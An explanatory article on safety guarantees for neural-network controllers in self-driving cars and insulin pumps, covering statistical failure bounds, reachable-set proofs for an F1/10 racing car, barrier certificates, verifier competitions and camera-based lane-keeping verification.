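# Safety guarantees for learned controllers in autonomous driving and healthcare

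## Learned controllers and the parts of a quantified safety claim

A learned controller is software, usually a neural network trained on data, that repeatedly reads sensors and chooses an action. It may steer and brake a car, or set the rate of an insulin pump. Engineers write the rules of a conventional controller and can inspect them. A learned controller's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set during training, and nobody can tell from those weights whether a car will stop for a pedestrian. Developers, researchers and regulators have therefore looked for other grounds for trusting such systems, often a number, such as at most one failure in a thousand trips, or a mathematical proof. A certificate is a safety claim of this kind together with its derivation and the assumptions behind it.

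### A car and an insulin pump

An end-to-end driving model takes camera images and a navigation command and outputs a plan, a row of points that the car should pass over in the next few seconds. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian et al., 2026) describes a setup in which a second program turns the plan into steering and acceleration commands, carries out only the first command, and then queries the model again with the new camera view. The time limit for each round is 250 milliseconds in one of the paper's two simulators and 100 milliseconds in the other.

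People with type 1 diabetes cannot make enough insulin and have to take it. In an automated system, a control algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor under the skin to set an insulin pump. Tejedor, Hjerde and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose*, trained neural networks to act as the control algorithm for one simulated patient. Every 30 minutes, the network received the last half hour of glucose readings and the last four pump settings. In the simplest version, it picked one of three insulin rates: zero, the patient's normal background rate, or three times that rate.

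Both systems run in a closed loop, so each action changes what the controller observes next. In the car, the effect shows within a fraction of a second. Short-acting insulin starts to work only after 30 to 60 minutes and peaks after about two to four hours, so a controller that used only glucose readings would detect no effect from its last dose and might well add another. Tejedor and colleagues included past pump settings for this reason. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that patients can cause the same problem by taking their mealtime dose late, because the pump has already responded to the rising glucose by then and the combined insulin can lower glucose too far.

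### Why errors build up

Developers commonly train driving models by imitation, so that the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why a low error rate on the recordings can mislead. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability η per step in situations that the human expert reached. The first mistake can carry the car into a situation that no expert was ever in, where the measured rate no longer applies and, in the worst case, every remaining step goes wrong too. The chance of a first mistake during a drive of T steps is at most Tη, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow like T²η rather than the Tη that the measured rate would suggest. Doubling the length of the drive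 then quadruples the expected number of mistakes in the worst case.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner actually reached, and adds the answers to the training data. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. Without such extra data, error can grow faster than quadratically. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which disturbances die out by themselves, yet a smooth, deterministic imitator ends up with an error that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps. They also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid this worst case.

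Real driving models show the gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released models on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded scene, the four models with a score planned 86–95% of the turns successfully. When the same four had to drive the turns in photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9% and 68%, under a more lenient rule. For one model, *LaWanle* also measured how often the plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path inside a junction. The plan left the corridor on 2–3% of frames when the car stood where the human had been, and on 12% when the model drove on from its own positions.

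Rotating the car by only 4° at the junction entry made three of the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. This happened only when the car was rotated towards one side, and that side differed between models. Errors do not always grow, since most models corrected the car's drift on straight road.

Closeness to human driving is a poor proxy for safety, so a safety claim has to be about how the controller drives in closed loop, where its actions affect what it encounters next. In simulated drives of one model, Zhang and colleagues found that plans from drives ending in a collision lay closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres away) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres). In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted a lane-keeping model to full driving, longer training on recordings gave the lowest error against recorded paths within its group of variants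 but also added the most at-fault failures in closed loop.

### What a claim consists of

A hypothetical quantified safety claim is "Version 7 of the software, driving in dry daylight on the mapped streets of one city, causes a collision on at most 1 trip in 1,000, with 95% confidence."

The collision is the unsafe event and the trip is the unit of exposure. One in 1,000 is the failure probability, ε, which is the largest chance of the unsafe event that the claim allows per unit. The 95% is the confidence, 1 − δ, which is how often the testing procedure would give a correct bound if the data were collected again. The streets, light and weather make up the operating domain, which is the set of conditions the system is approved for. In medicine, the most important part of the operating domain is the patient population. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Control-IQ, an automated insulin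 system, for people aged two and over with type 1 diabetes (Medical Xpress, *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds*, 2024). A claim about those patients does not cover a pregnant woman with another form of diabetes.

The assumptions are mostly unstated. The example assumes, among other things, that the test trips resembled the trips in service, that the outcome of one trip did not affect the next, that somebody recorded every collision, and that the car still runs version 7.

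Even the definition of the unsafe event is a choice. For insulin, the acute danger is low glucose. A severe low can kill within hours, while high glucose does most of its damage over years. The usual healthy range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and Tejedor and colleagues penalised their networks when glucose left this range in either direction. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that blocks any action it predicts will take glucose below 54, and an earlier training scheme with a special penalty at 40 or below. "At most one low per thousand days" would mean quite different things depending on whether the threshold for a low is 70, 54 or 40.

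### Every state of a model, or a sample of trials

Some certificates contain no ε. They rest on a proof that, in a mathematical model of the car, the road and the sensors, no starting state in a given set can lead to the unsafe event under any disturbance the model allows. *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, describes the building block for neural networks. Given a range of inputs, it computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output, though it may be wider than necessary. If that range contains no forbidden outputs, no input in the set can produce one. Repeating such calculations step by step around the control loop encloses the reachable set, which is every state the system can get into according to the model. Once safety is proved, the failure probability within the model is zero, and the only remaining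 doubt is whether the model fits the real system.

The other kind of certificate treats the system as a black box and counts failures in sampled trials. Corso, Moss and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal proof, so researchers developed simulation-based methods. Sampling works for a controller of any size. The resulting claim also allows some failures, so it stays true even if one starting position always ends in a crash, as long as that position is rare.

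Driving tests by Gao and colleagues suggest that the safe region can be patchy. In one simulator, they tested each turn from eight slightly different starts, most of them shifted by half a metre, 3° or one metre per second. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on between 23% and 41% of the turns. A successful run from one start is therefore weak evidence that the controller would succeed from half a metre to the side.

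### The zero-failure test

The simplest sampled certificate comes from a test without any failures. Suppose testers run n independent trials, each with the same unknown failure probability. If that probability were ε or more, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials would be at most (1 − ε) multiplied by itself n times. The testers therefore choose n large enough that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Suppose testers choose the number of independent trials, n, so that (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. If they then see no failure, either the true failure probability is below ε or an event with probability at most δ occurred. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 failure-free trials.

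For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is approximately −ε, and −ln 0.05 is about 3, so the condition becomes n ≈ 3/ε. This is the "rule of three": no failures in n trials support a failure probability of at most about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A claim of at most one death per 100 million miles would need roughly 300 million miles without a death. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) applies the same factor, given as 2.99, to fatal accidents per kilometre, and raises it to 9.21 for 99.99% confidence. Cutting δ by a factor of 500, from 0.05 to 0.0001, therefore roughly triples the testing required, whereas cutting ε by the same factor multiplies it by 500.

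The two numbers are easy to confuse. If a hundred teams each ran 2,995 trials on a controller whose failure probability is exactly 0.001, about five would see no failures and wrongly conclude that its failure probability is below 0.001. The 5% is how often the procedure gives a misleading result, not how often the car crashes. It also assumes that each team tests only once. A developer who discards a failed campaign and starts again, up to three attempts in all, raises the chance of a misleading clean result from 5% to 14%.

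Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed for the same claim from 2,995 to about 4,740. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) used a different statistical method and also found that one more failure in road testing significantly increases the driving required. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) derives how many more fatality-free miles must follow a death before the original claim is supported again.

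Small tests support only weak safety claims. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated a car overtaking on a highway. A crude driving program ignored the other vehicles, and a learned safety filter took over when it predicted danger. The best of five filters had one violation (a collision or a departure from the road) in 50 runs, a rate of 2%, but at 95% confidence this result rules out only rates above about 9%. For larger tests, the researchers derive a bound with a different method, conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin with a known rate of coverage. With zero failures, their result reduces to the same (1 − ε)^n.

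The bound depends heavily on the trips being independent. Suppose the 2,995 trips were really about 300 routes driven ten times each, and the route alone determined whether the car failed. The testers would then have only about 300 independent observations, and the bound would be near 1%, ten times the bound they reported.

### Why the unit matters

If a controller has a 0.001 chance of failing on each trip, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent trips is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Someone who commutes both ways every day makes 1,000 trips in about 16 months, and a fleet making 1,000 trips a day should expect an average of one failure daily. For an insulin controller that sets the pump every half hour, a failure chance of 0.001 per *decision* comes to nearly 5% per day, while 0.001 per *day* comes to about 31% over a year.

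Some of these conversions, including the 63% figure, also assume that failures are independent. If all the failures happen at one bad junction, most commuters will never experience one and a few will experience several. The average of one failure per 1,000 trips holds even when failures cluster like this.

Converting trips into miles is also difficult because risk varies along a road. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulators, four of the models passed 33–56% of turns but 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road. Any failure rate per mile for these models therefore depends heavily on how many turns the miles include.

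### How a correct certificate can disappoint

A system may still do harm even if the derivation is sound and the data honestly reported, because the claim may be about something other than that harm. Gao and colleagues measured only turning, so under their scoring a car that runs a red light or crosses a lane marking still passes. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a model with a perfect score could run every red light in the test. A reader who took "passes the turn" to mean "turns safely" would misunderstand which unsafe event the score covers.

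A safety proof can also rest on a model that does not match the real system. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues examined an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline under the control of a neural network. They had verified its behaviour in a mathematical model under six assumptions, including that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts and that its distance estimates stay within a fixed error. If a strong current breaks the first of these assumptions or murky water breaks the second, the vehicle may hit an obstacle despite the proof. They also note that a broken assumption does not always cause harm. For example, a detector's tendency to miss obstacles does no harm while it has the obstacle in view.

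Conditions may change after the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the evidence and those met in use, and a larger sample does not cure it. One model in the turning study, WA-JEPA, passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Thousands of extra turns in the first simulator would have pinned down the 68% more precisely and given no warning of the 9%. (The simulators differ in their scenes and in their handling of the car, so it is hard to say which change did the damage.)

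Finally, the software changes. Gao and colleagues tested the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on turns at junctions, which it was not designed to handle. It passed 19% of them. After they retrained 5% of its parameters, it passed 76% in the same simulator. An equally small update could presumably make the model worse, and the old version's record would not reveal it.

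Even a change meant to add caution can make a system less safe. When Tabbara and colleagues made their safety filters take over earlier, violations did not fall steadily, and at one cautious setting the worst filter had violations in 22% of its runs. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of runs and partly to the filters' training, which mostly covered situations where danger was already close. Taking over earlier put the filters in situations that were rare in their training. The researchers therefore ran new trials on the finished combination of driver and filter, and certified only that combination.

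## A neural-network racing car proved safe in a mathematical model

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car for research on autonomous driving. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks to steer one through hallways with right-angled turns. They tried to prove in a mathematical model that each network would keep the car away from the walls, then used the same networks to drive the real car.

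### The car, the model and the property

A laser scanner on the car sends out up to 1,081 rays across 270 degrees and measures the distance to the first surface each ray hits, up to five metres away. Ten times a second, the network receives some of these distances and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees left or right, while the throttle stays constant.

The motion part of the model is a "bicycle model", which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. The car's state consists of its position (x, y), speed v and heading θ. If the network steers at angle δ, the state changes at these rates per second:

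- x changes at v cos θ, and y at v sin θ
- θ changes at (v / 0.45) tan δ, where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles
- v changes at 1.633 × (2.4 − v), so the car settles at 2.4 metres per second

The sensing part of the model calculates each ray's reading as the perpendicular distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. This formula works because the walls are flat and their positions are known. Camera images have no formula this simple. Readings from rays that hit the wall at a shallow angle are very sensitive to the car's heading. With a wall one metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 0.15 millimetres for a ray that hits the wall squarely, but by about 27 centimetres for a ray 75 degrees off.

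For each of 16 networks, Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and took 21, 41 or 61 rays as input.

### One cycle of a reachable-set calculation

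A reachable-set calculation follows every start in the strip at once. One cycle, which covers a tenth of a second for the racing car, goes like this:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as every position in a small box with every heading within half a degree.
2. For each laser ray, work out the range of distances it could report from anywhere in that set. Near a corner, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the calculation then has to follow both possibilities.
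3. Pass these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range that contains every steering angle it could output.
4. Apply the equations of motion to every state in the set with every steering angle in the range, and enclose the results in a new set.

If the new set contains no state within 0.3 metres of a wall, it becomes the starting set for the next cycle. Covering seven seconds takes 70 cycles.

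The exact sets soon have shapes too complicated to compute, so the tool encloses them in simpler, larger ones, a technique called over-approximation. The proof stays sound because every state the car can reach in the model lies inside the larger set. If the larger set is safe, the car is too. But if the larger set touches a wall, the car may be about to crash, or the set may just be too large.

A braking car shows how this happens. Suppose it is between 10 and 14 metres from an obstacle, and once a second a controller sets its speed, in metres per second, to half the remaining distance. (To keep the arithmetic short, the speed changes instantly.) The distance then halves every second, to between 5 and 7 metres and then to between 2.5 and 3.5, and the car never hits anything. Interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, gives a looser answer:

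| | Distance at start | Speed | Distance one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First second | 10 to 14 | 5 to 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 to 14 − 5 = 9 |
| Second second | 3 to 9 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 to 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 |

A negative distance means a collision, so the proof attempt fails even though the car is safe. The error first arises in 10 − 7, which subtracts the highest speed from the shortest distance. A car 10 metres away drives at 5, never at 7, but the intervals don't record which speed goes with which distance.

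A common remedy is to split the starting set. Starting from 10 to 12 metres, the same arithmetic gives 4 to 7 and then 0.5 to 5. Starting from 12 to 14, it gives 5 to 8 and then 1 to 5.5. Both halves are safe, so the whole set is safe, but the calculation must be done twice. Another remedy is to describe sets in a way that preserves more of the links. Verisig, the tool in the racing-car study, uses polynomials with an interval for the remaining error.

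### What the proofs cost

Ivanov and colleagues also had to split their starting strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide, or 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres where that failed. Verisig fully verified seven of the 12 networks with 21 rays. Each of the seven needed 40 or 100 slices, which took an average of one to 2.4 hours each, depending on the network. Verifying seven seconds of driving therefore took between 42 and 115 hours of processing per network, although an 80-core machine could work on many slices at once.

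With 41 rays, the smaller network took 3.3 hours per slice, and two of its 100 slices did not finish within 24 hours, leaving four millimetres of the starting strip unproved. The tool could not verify the larger 41-ray network or either 61-ray network, and the scanner's full 1,081 rays were far more than it could handle. Only about a tenth of the computing time went on the neural network. Most of the rest went on calculating the car's motion and working out which wall each ray might hit.

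### What happened in the hallway

The researchers tested each of the 12 networks with 21 rays in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each network drove ten seven-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unaltered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a more lenient test than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof. The networks were trained by trial and error, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG or a later variant called TD3.

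| Training algorithm and neurons per layer | Networks verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The seven verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 in the unmodified hallway, where one of them crashed in all ten of its runs. The five unverified networks crashed in 5 of 50 runs with the surfaces covered and in 21 of 50 in the unmodified hallway, so verification was at best a weak predictor of crashes. The training algorithm was a much better predictor. In the unmodified hallway, the DDPG networks crashed in 38 of 60 runs and the TD3 networks in 6 of 60.

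The effort needed for a proof gave some indication of how the network behaves. Both verified DDPG networks needed slices of 0.2 centimetres, whereas 0.5 centimetres was enough for the verified TD3 networks with 21 rays. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for thin slices as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input.

Faulty laser readings caused the crashes. When a ray glances off a reflective surface, the scanner detects no obstacle in that direction. This never happens in the mathematical model, where every ray returns the correct distance to a wall. The researchers then removed five rays at random around the turn in simulation and got similar crashes. Of the four networks they show, one was safe in 24% of these runs and the best in 83%. They tried to train a network that could handle missing rays but did not succeed.

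### Barrier certificates

The racing-car proof stops after seven seconds. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. In the version that Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use, B has to meet three conditions, for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

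1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. B(next state) ≤ λ × B(x) for every state x outside the unsafe region.

The system starts with B at or below zero. By condition 3, the next value of B is at most λ times the current one, so it is also at or below zero, and the same holds at every later step. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, the system never enters one.

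For the braking car, B = −distance works, with λ = 0.5. B starts between −14 and −10, and it is positive only if the distance is negative, which means a collision. The distance halves every second, so B does too, and condition 3 holds exactly. This proves the car safe forever, whereas the intervals above could no longer prove safety after two seconds.

Finding B is the hard part. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B, and must then show that the conditions hold at every state, not only the ones they tried. Lv and colleagues check the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin large enough to cover any change in the functions between neighbouring grid points.

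### Repairing a certificate after a new obstacle appears

A new obstacle can invalidate a barrier certificate. The states it occupies are now unsafe, but B may still be negative there, and the controller may drive into the obstacle. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle, keep the original controller and certificate outside the box, and look for a new certificate inside it.

They first keep the controller and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network, which takes the least computation. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If it has no solution, they adjust the controller too, and if that doesn't succeed within a time limit, they retrain both networks inside the box. Finally, they check that condition 3 holds whenever the system crosses the border, between the old function on one side and a scaled version of the new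 one on the other.

The method succeeded on four small simulated systems, with five obstacles added one after another. The first repair took 50 and 68 seconds on two systems, but 322 seconds for a car climbing a hill and 932 for a pendulum, both of which needed retraining inside the box. Repairs for the second and third obstacles took 11 to 86 seconds. Retraining everything from scratch worked only for the first obstacle, and only on three of the four systems. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times over full retraining comes from those three cases, where it ranged from about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

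A car on a road cannot wait 50 seconds for a new proof, so something else, such as a monitor that overrides the controller, would have to keep it safe in the meantime. Lv and colleagues intend their method for places like mines, where a machine meets the same new obstacle repeatedly. Their proof also assumes that the perception system locates the obstacle correctly, so it does not cover obstacles that the sensors miss or misplace.

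### How large the verified controllers are

The racing-car study is several years old, but the limits on controller size remain. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems with neural-network controllers. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The problems were the same as in the previous edition, described by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before, some of them faster.

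One of the problems involves a cruise controller whose network has five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front suddenly brakes, and for five seconds the controller has to keep a gap of 10 metres plus the distance its own car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved in under four seconds that it does, though one modelled the network as acting continuously rather than ten times a second.

Other problems show the effect of over-approximation. For a small drone, JuliaReach completed its proof only after shrinking the range of starting positions and speeds to a hundredth of its width. CROWN-Reach proved the full range by cutting it into 1,024 boxes, which took 58 minutes, and CORA needed 33 seconds. No tool solved the spacecraft-docking problem, although simulated runs looked fine. In CORA's attempt, the reachable set grew too large to be useful.

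Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot driving around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with ordinary training and about two seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, also use reachable sets in training, working backwards from the target to find states with a safe route to it. They note that verification still scales poorly to many dimensions and long time spans, and they give only a statistical guarantee for their own finished controller.

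Verification can handle much larger networks when it only has to cover a single pass from input to output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on problems that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 5,600 in a 21-ray racing network with 64 neurons per layer. The usual question for a classifier is whether small changes to an image can change its label. Looseness in the answer doesn't carry over from one cycle to the next, as it does in a closed loop like the braking car's.

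### Rounding and faulty verifiers

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Suppose the true lower bound on a car's distance from an obstacle is slightly below zero, and rounding raises it slightly above zero. The tool then reports that the car is safe when this hasn't been proved. A careful verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the sets slightly larger but keeps them sound. Even then, the chip in the car may add the same numbers in a different order from the verifier and produce a slightly different steering angle.

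Rounding also makes it harder to judge verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an edition with eight teams in a competition that had run for years. The competition's rules used to accept counterexamples that exceeded a problem's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required inputs to respect the limits exactly and recomputed every output with one fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

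Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, the organisers counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample from the winner, α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955, and its developer found that a last-minute bug had produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with no recorded errors. The organisers eventually want every tool to output proofs of its answers so that people can check them.

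### Can anyone build a good enough model of the world?

The racing car crashed because the hallway differed from the model. Some researchers want to use proofs of this kind for far more powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the racing-car study, the world model consists of the bicycle model and the formula for the rays, the specification is the 0.3-metre margin, and the verifier is Verisig.

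Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs hold for models and not for the physical world. Dickson doubted that anyone could model the systems that matter most, such as human bodies and societies, or measure their starting conditions, precisely enough for strong guarantees. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argued in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach does not need a complete model of the world. Where a model's builders do not know what will happen, they can make it allow every possibility, and a proof then covers them all.

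For the racing car, a deliberately vague model would allow any ray to return no reading. Proof attempts would then have correctly failed for the networks that crashed in simulation with five rays missing. That would have warned the researchers before the car hit anything, which is a real advantage of the cautious approach. But they would also have had no certificate, since they could not train a network that coped with missing rays. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can be loose enough to include what really happens and still tight enough for a useful controller to be proved safe.

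A simulator can fail to match its written specification, even though comparing those two is much simpler than comparing a model with the world. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) examined a published case study of a neural network driving on a highway. They proved, for a model with a single lane, that the car never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. When they applied this result, they found that the simulator supplied with the case study did not match its specification. They tried to fix the mismatches and found numerous counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the simulator.

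With an explicit model, people at least know which conditions to watch. Ivanov and colleagues knew that their proof depended on correct laser readings. After they covered most of the reflective surfaces, crashes by the same 12 networks fell from 44 in 120 runs to 11.

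## Camera-based lane following and the problem of specifying images

The racing-car proof relied on a formula that gives every laser reading from the positions of the car and the walls. Nobody has such a formula for a camera on a road. A camera at the same spot in a lane takes a different image when the sun moves, the asphalt gets wet, the paint wears off or a lorry casts a shadow. A proof that a camera-steered car stays in its lane has to cover every image the camera might take from each position, so somebody first has to define that set of images.

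### Why nobody can define the set

Allowing every possible image would be sound, but it would make safety impossible to prove. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^308 forms. Some of them show a sharp left bend, which the camera would never see on a straight road. If the set includes them, the network could steer in any direction at any moment. Allowing only recorded images makes the set too small, because new images will differ from all of them in some pixels.

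The useful set lies in between and contains the images that look like this road from this position. People can recognise these images but cannot define them with a rule about pixels. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to specify even lane markings in terms of pixel colours. The exception is an artificial world, and they describe a project that built roads from triangles in 3D design software, so that geometry determines exactly what the camera sees from every point. Verifying a vehicle in the largest of these worlds, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour.

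Camera images are also large. LaneNet, the lane-detecting network in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers each. Ivanov and colleagues could not verify a racing-car network with only 61 inputs.

### A generator in place of the camera

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second neural network to produce the images. This generator takes the car's state, including its heading and offset from the lane centre, and ten further numbers between −1 and 1 that stand for everything else that affects the view, such as light and road texture. It outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator learned from 20,000 pairs of images and states from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. During training,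 another network was trained to distinguish the generator's images from the recorded ones, and the generator improved until this became difficult.

The generator and the controller, joined end to end, form one network that turns a state and ten numbers into a steering command. This network has few enough inputs for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, to compute bounds that contain every steering command the ten numbers can produce, whatever their values. The reachable-set calculation then runs for K time steps, as it does for the racing car.

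A result about generated images carries over to real ones only if the generator can come close to everything the camera might see. Let h(s, ω) be the real image from state s in conditions ω, and g(s, z) the generated image for the ten numbers z. Ma and colleagues assume that for every s and every ω there is some z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ τ,

where τ is a fixed tolerance. The calculation has to allow for every image within τ of a generated one. Their first theorem states that, under this assumption, the calculated reachable set contains every state the real car can reach. The proof goes one step at a time. If the set contains the car's true state now, the true image lies within τ of an image the generator can produce from that state. The calculation has therefore included the steering command the controller actually gives, and the next set contains the car's next true state.

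This calculation covers one starting state at a time, so Ma and colleagues repeat it for n starts drawn independently at random. Suppose it proves v of them safe. Their second theorem says that, with confidence 1 − δ,

probability that a random start is safe for K steps ≥ v/n − √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The subtracted term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much a sample proportion is likely to differ from the true one. The bound is distribution-free, so it holds for any distribution of starts, as long as the car in use starts from the same distribution as the sample.

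Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, which makes the subtracted term 0.030. Even if the verifier proved every start safe, the bound could not exceed 97.0%, whereas the zero-failure formula would give 99.85%. Hoeffding's inequality is convenient because it works for any number of failures, but it is loose when failures are rare. A bound of 99.9% would take at least 1.8 million starts with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 2,995 in the zero-failure test.

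The method is "semi-probabilistic" because it mixes proof and sampling. For each sampled start, the verifier proves safety for all values of the ten numbers. Safety from other starts is inferred statistically. Both the proof and the 95% figure assume that the generated images match real ones.

To check that assumption, Ma and colleagues took images from a separate test set and searched for the input numbers that best reproduced each one. The average error fell quickly as they increased the generator's input from two numbers to 64. But the theorem needs a limit on the largest error, which an average doesn't provide. If the generator matched 999 images almost perfectly and missed one completely, the average error would be low but the assumption would be false.

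### Results in CARLA and a miniature city

The controller first learned to imitate a conventional lane-keeping program. Ma and colleagues then trained it with a penalty that grew as the calculated bounds on the car's offset moved away from the lane centre. They gradually lengthened the time horizon and showed the controller difficult starting conditions more often.

In CARLA, this training gave higher safety bounds than three existing methods for safe control, and the controller still followed the lane well in 100 test drives of 200 steps. The paper plots the bounds against K without stating values, so the ranking is its clearest result. The ranking was the same for a physical F1/10 car in a miniature city. For that experiment, the researchers adapted the CARLA generator using only 400 real photographs, which they labelled by hand. The bound for the physical car is therefore still calculated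 over generated images.

In both experiments, the car counted as unsafe when it left its lane, defined as an offset of more than one metre. But in a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide already touches the line at an offset of 85 centimetres. The threshold is presumably scaled for the miniature car, since a full metre would be nearly three lane widths. Ma and colleagues list the small greyscale images as a limitation, and LaneNet's images contain about 3,000 times as many numbers.

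### Bounding the error instead of the image

In many driving systems, a perception network reduces the image to a few estimates, such as the offset from the lane centre, and a conventional controller uses them to steer. Safety then depends on how wrong the estimates can be. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a bad speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

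Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, turned this idea into a method for lane keeping. Its central object, which researchers now call a perception contract, specifies for each true state the estimates that the perception network may output. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every safe state and every environment covered, the network's actual estimate is among those allowed.
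- **Correctness:** from every safe state, steering by any allowed estimate leads to another safe state.

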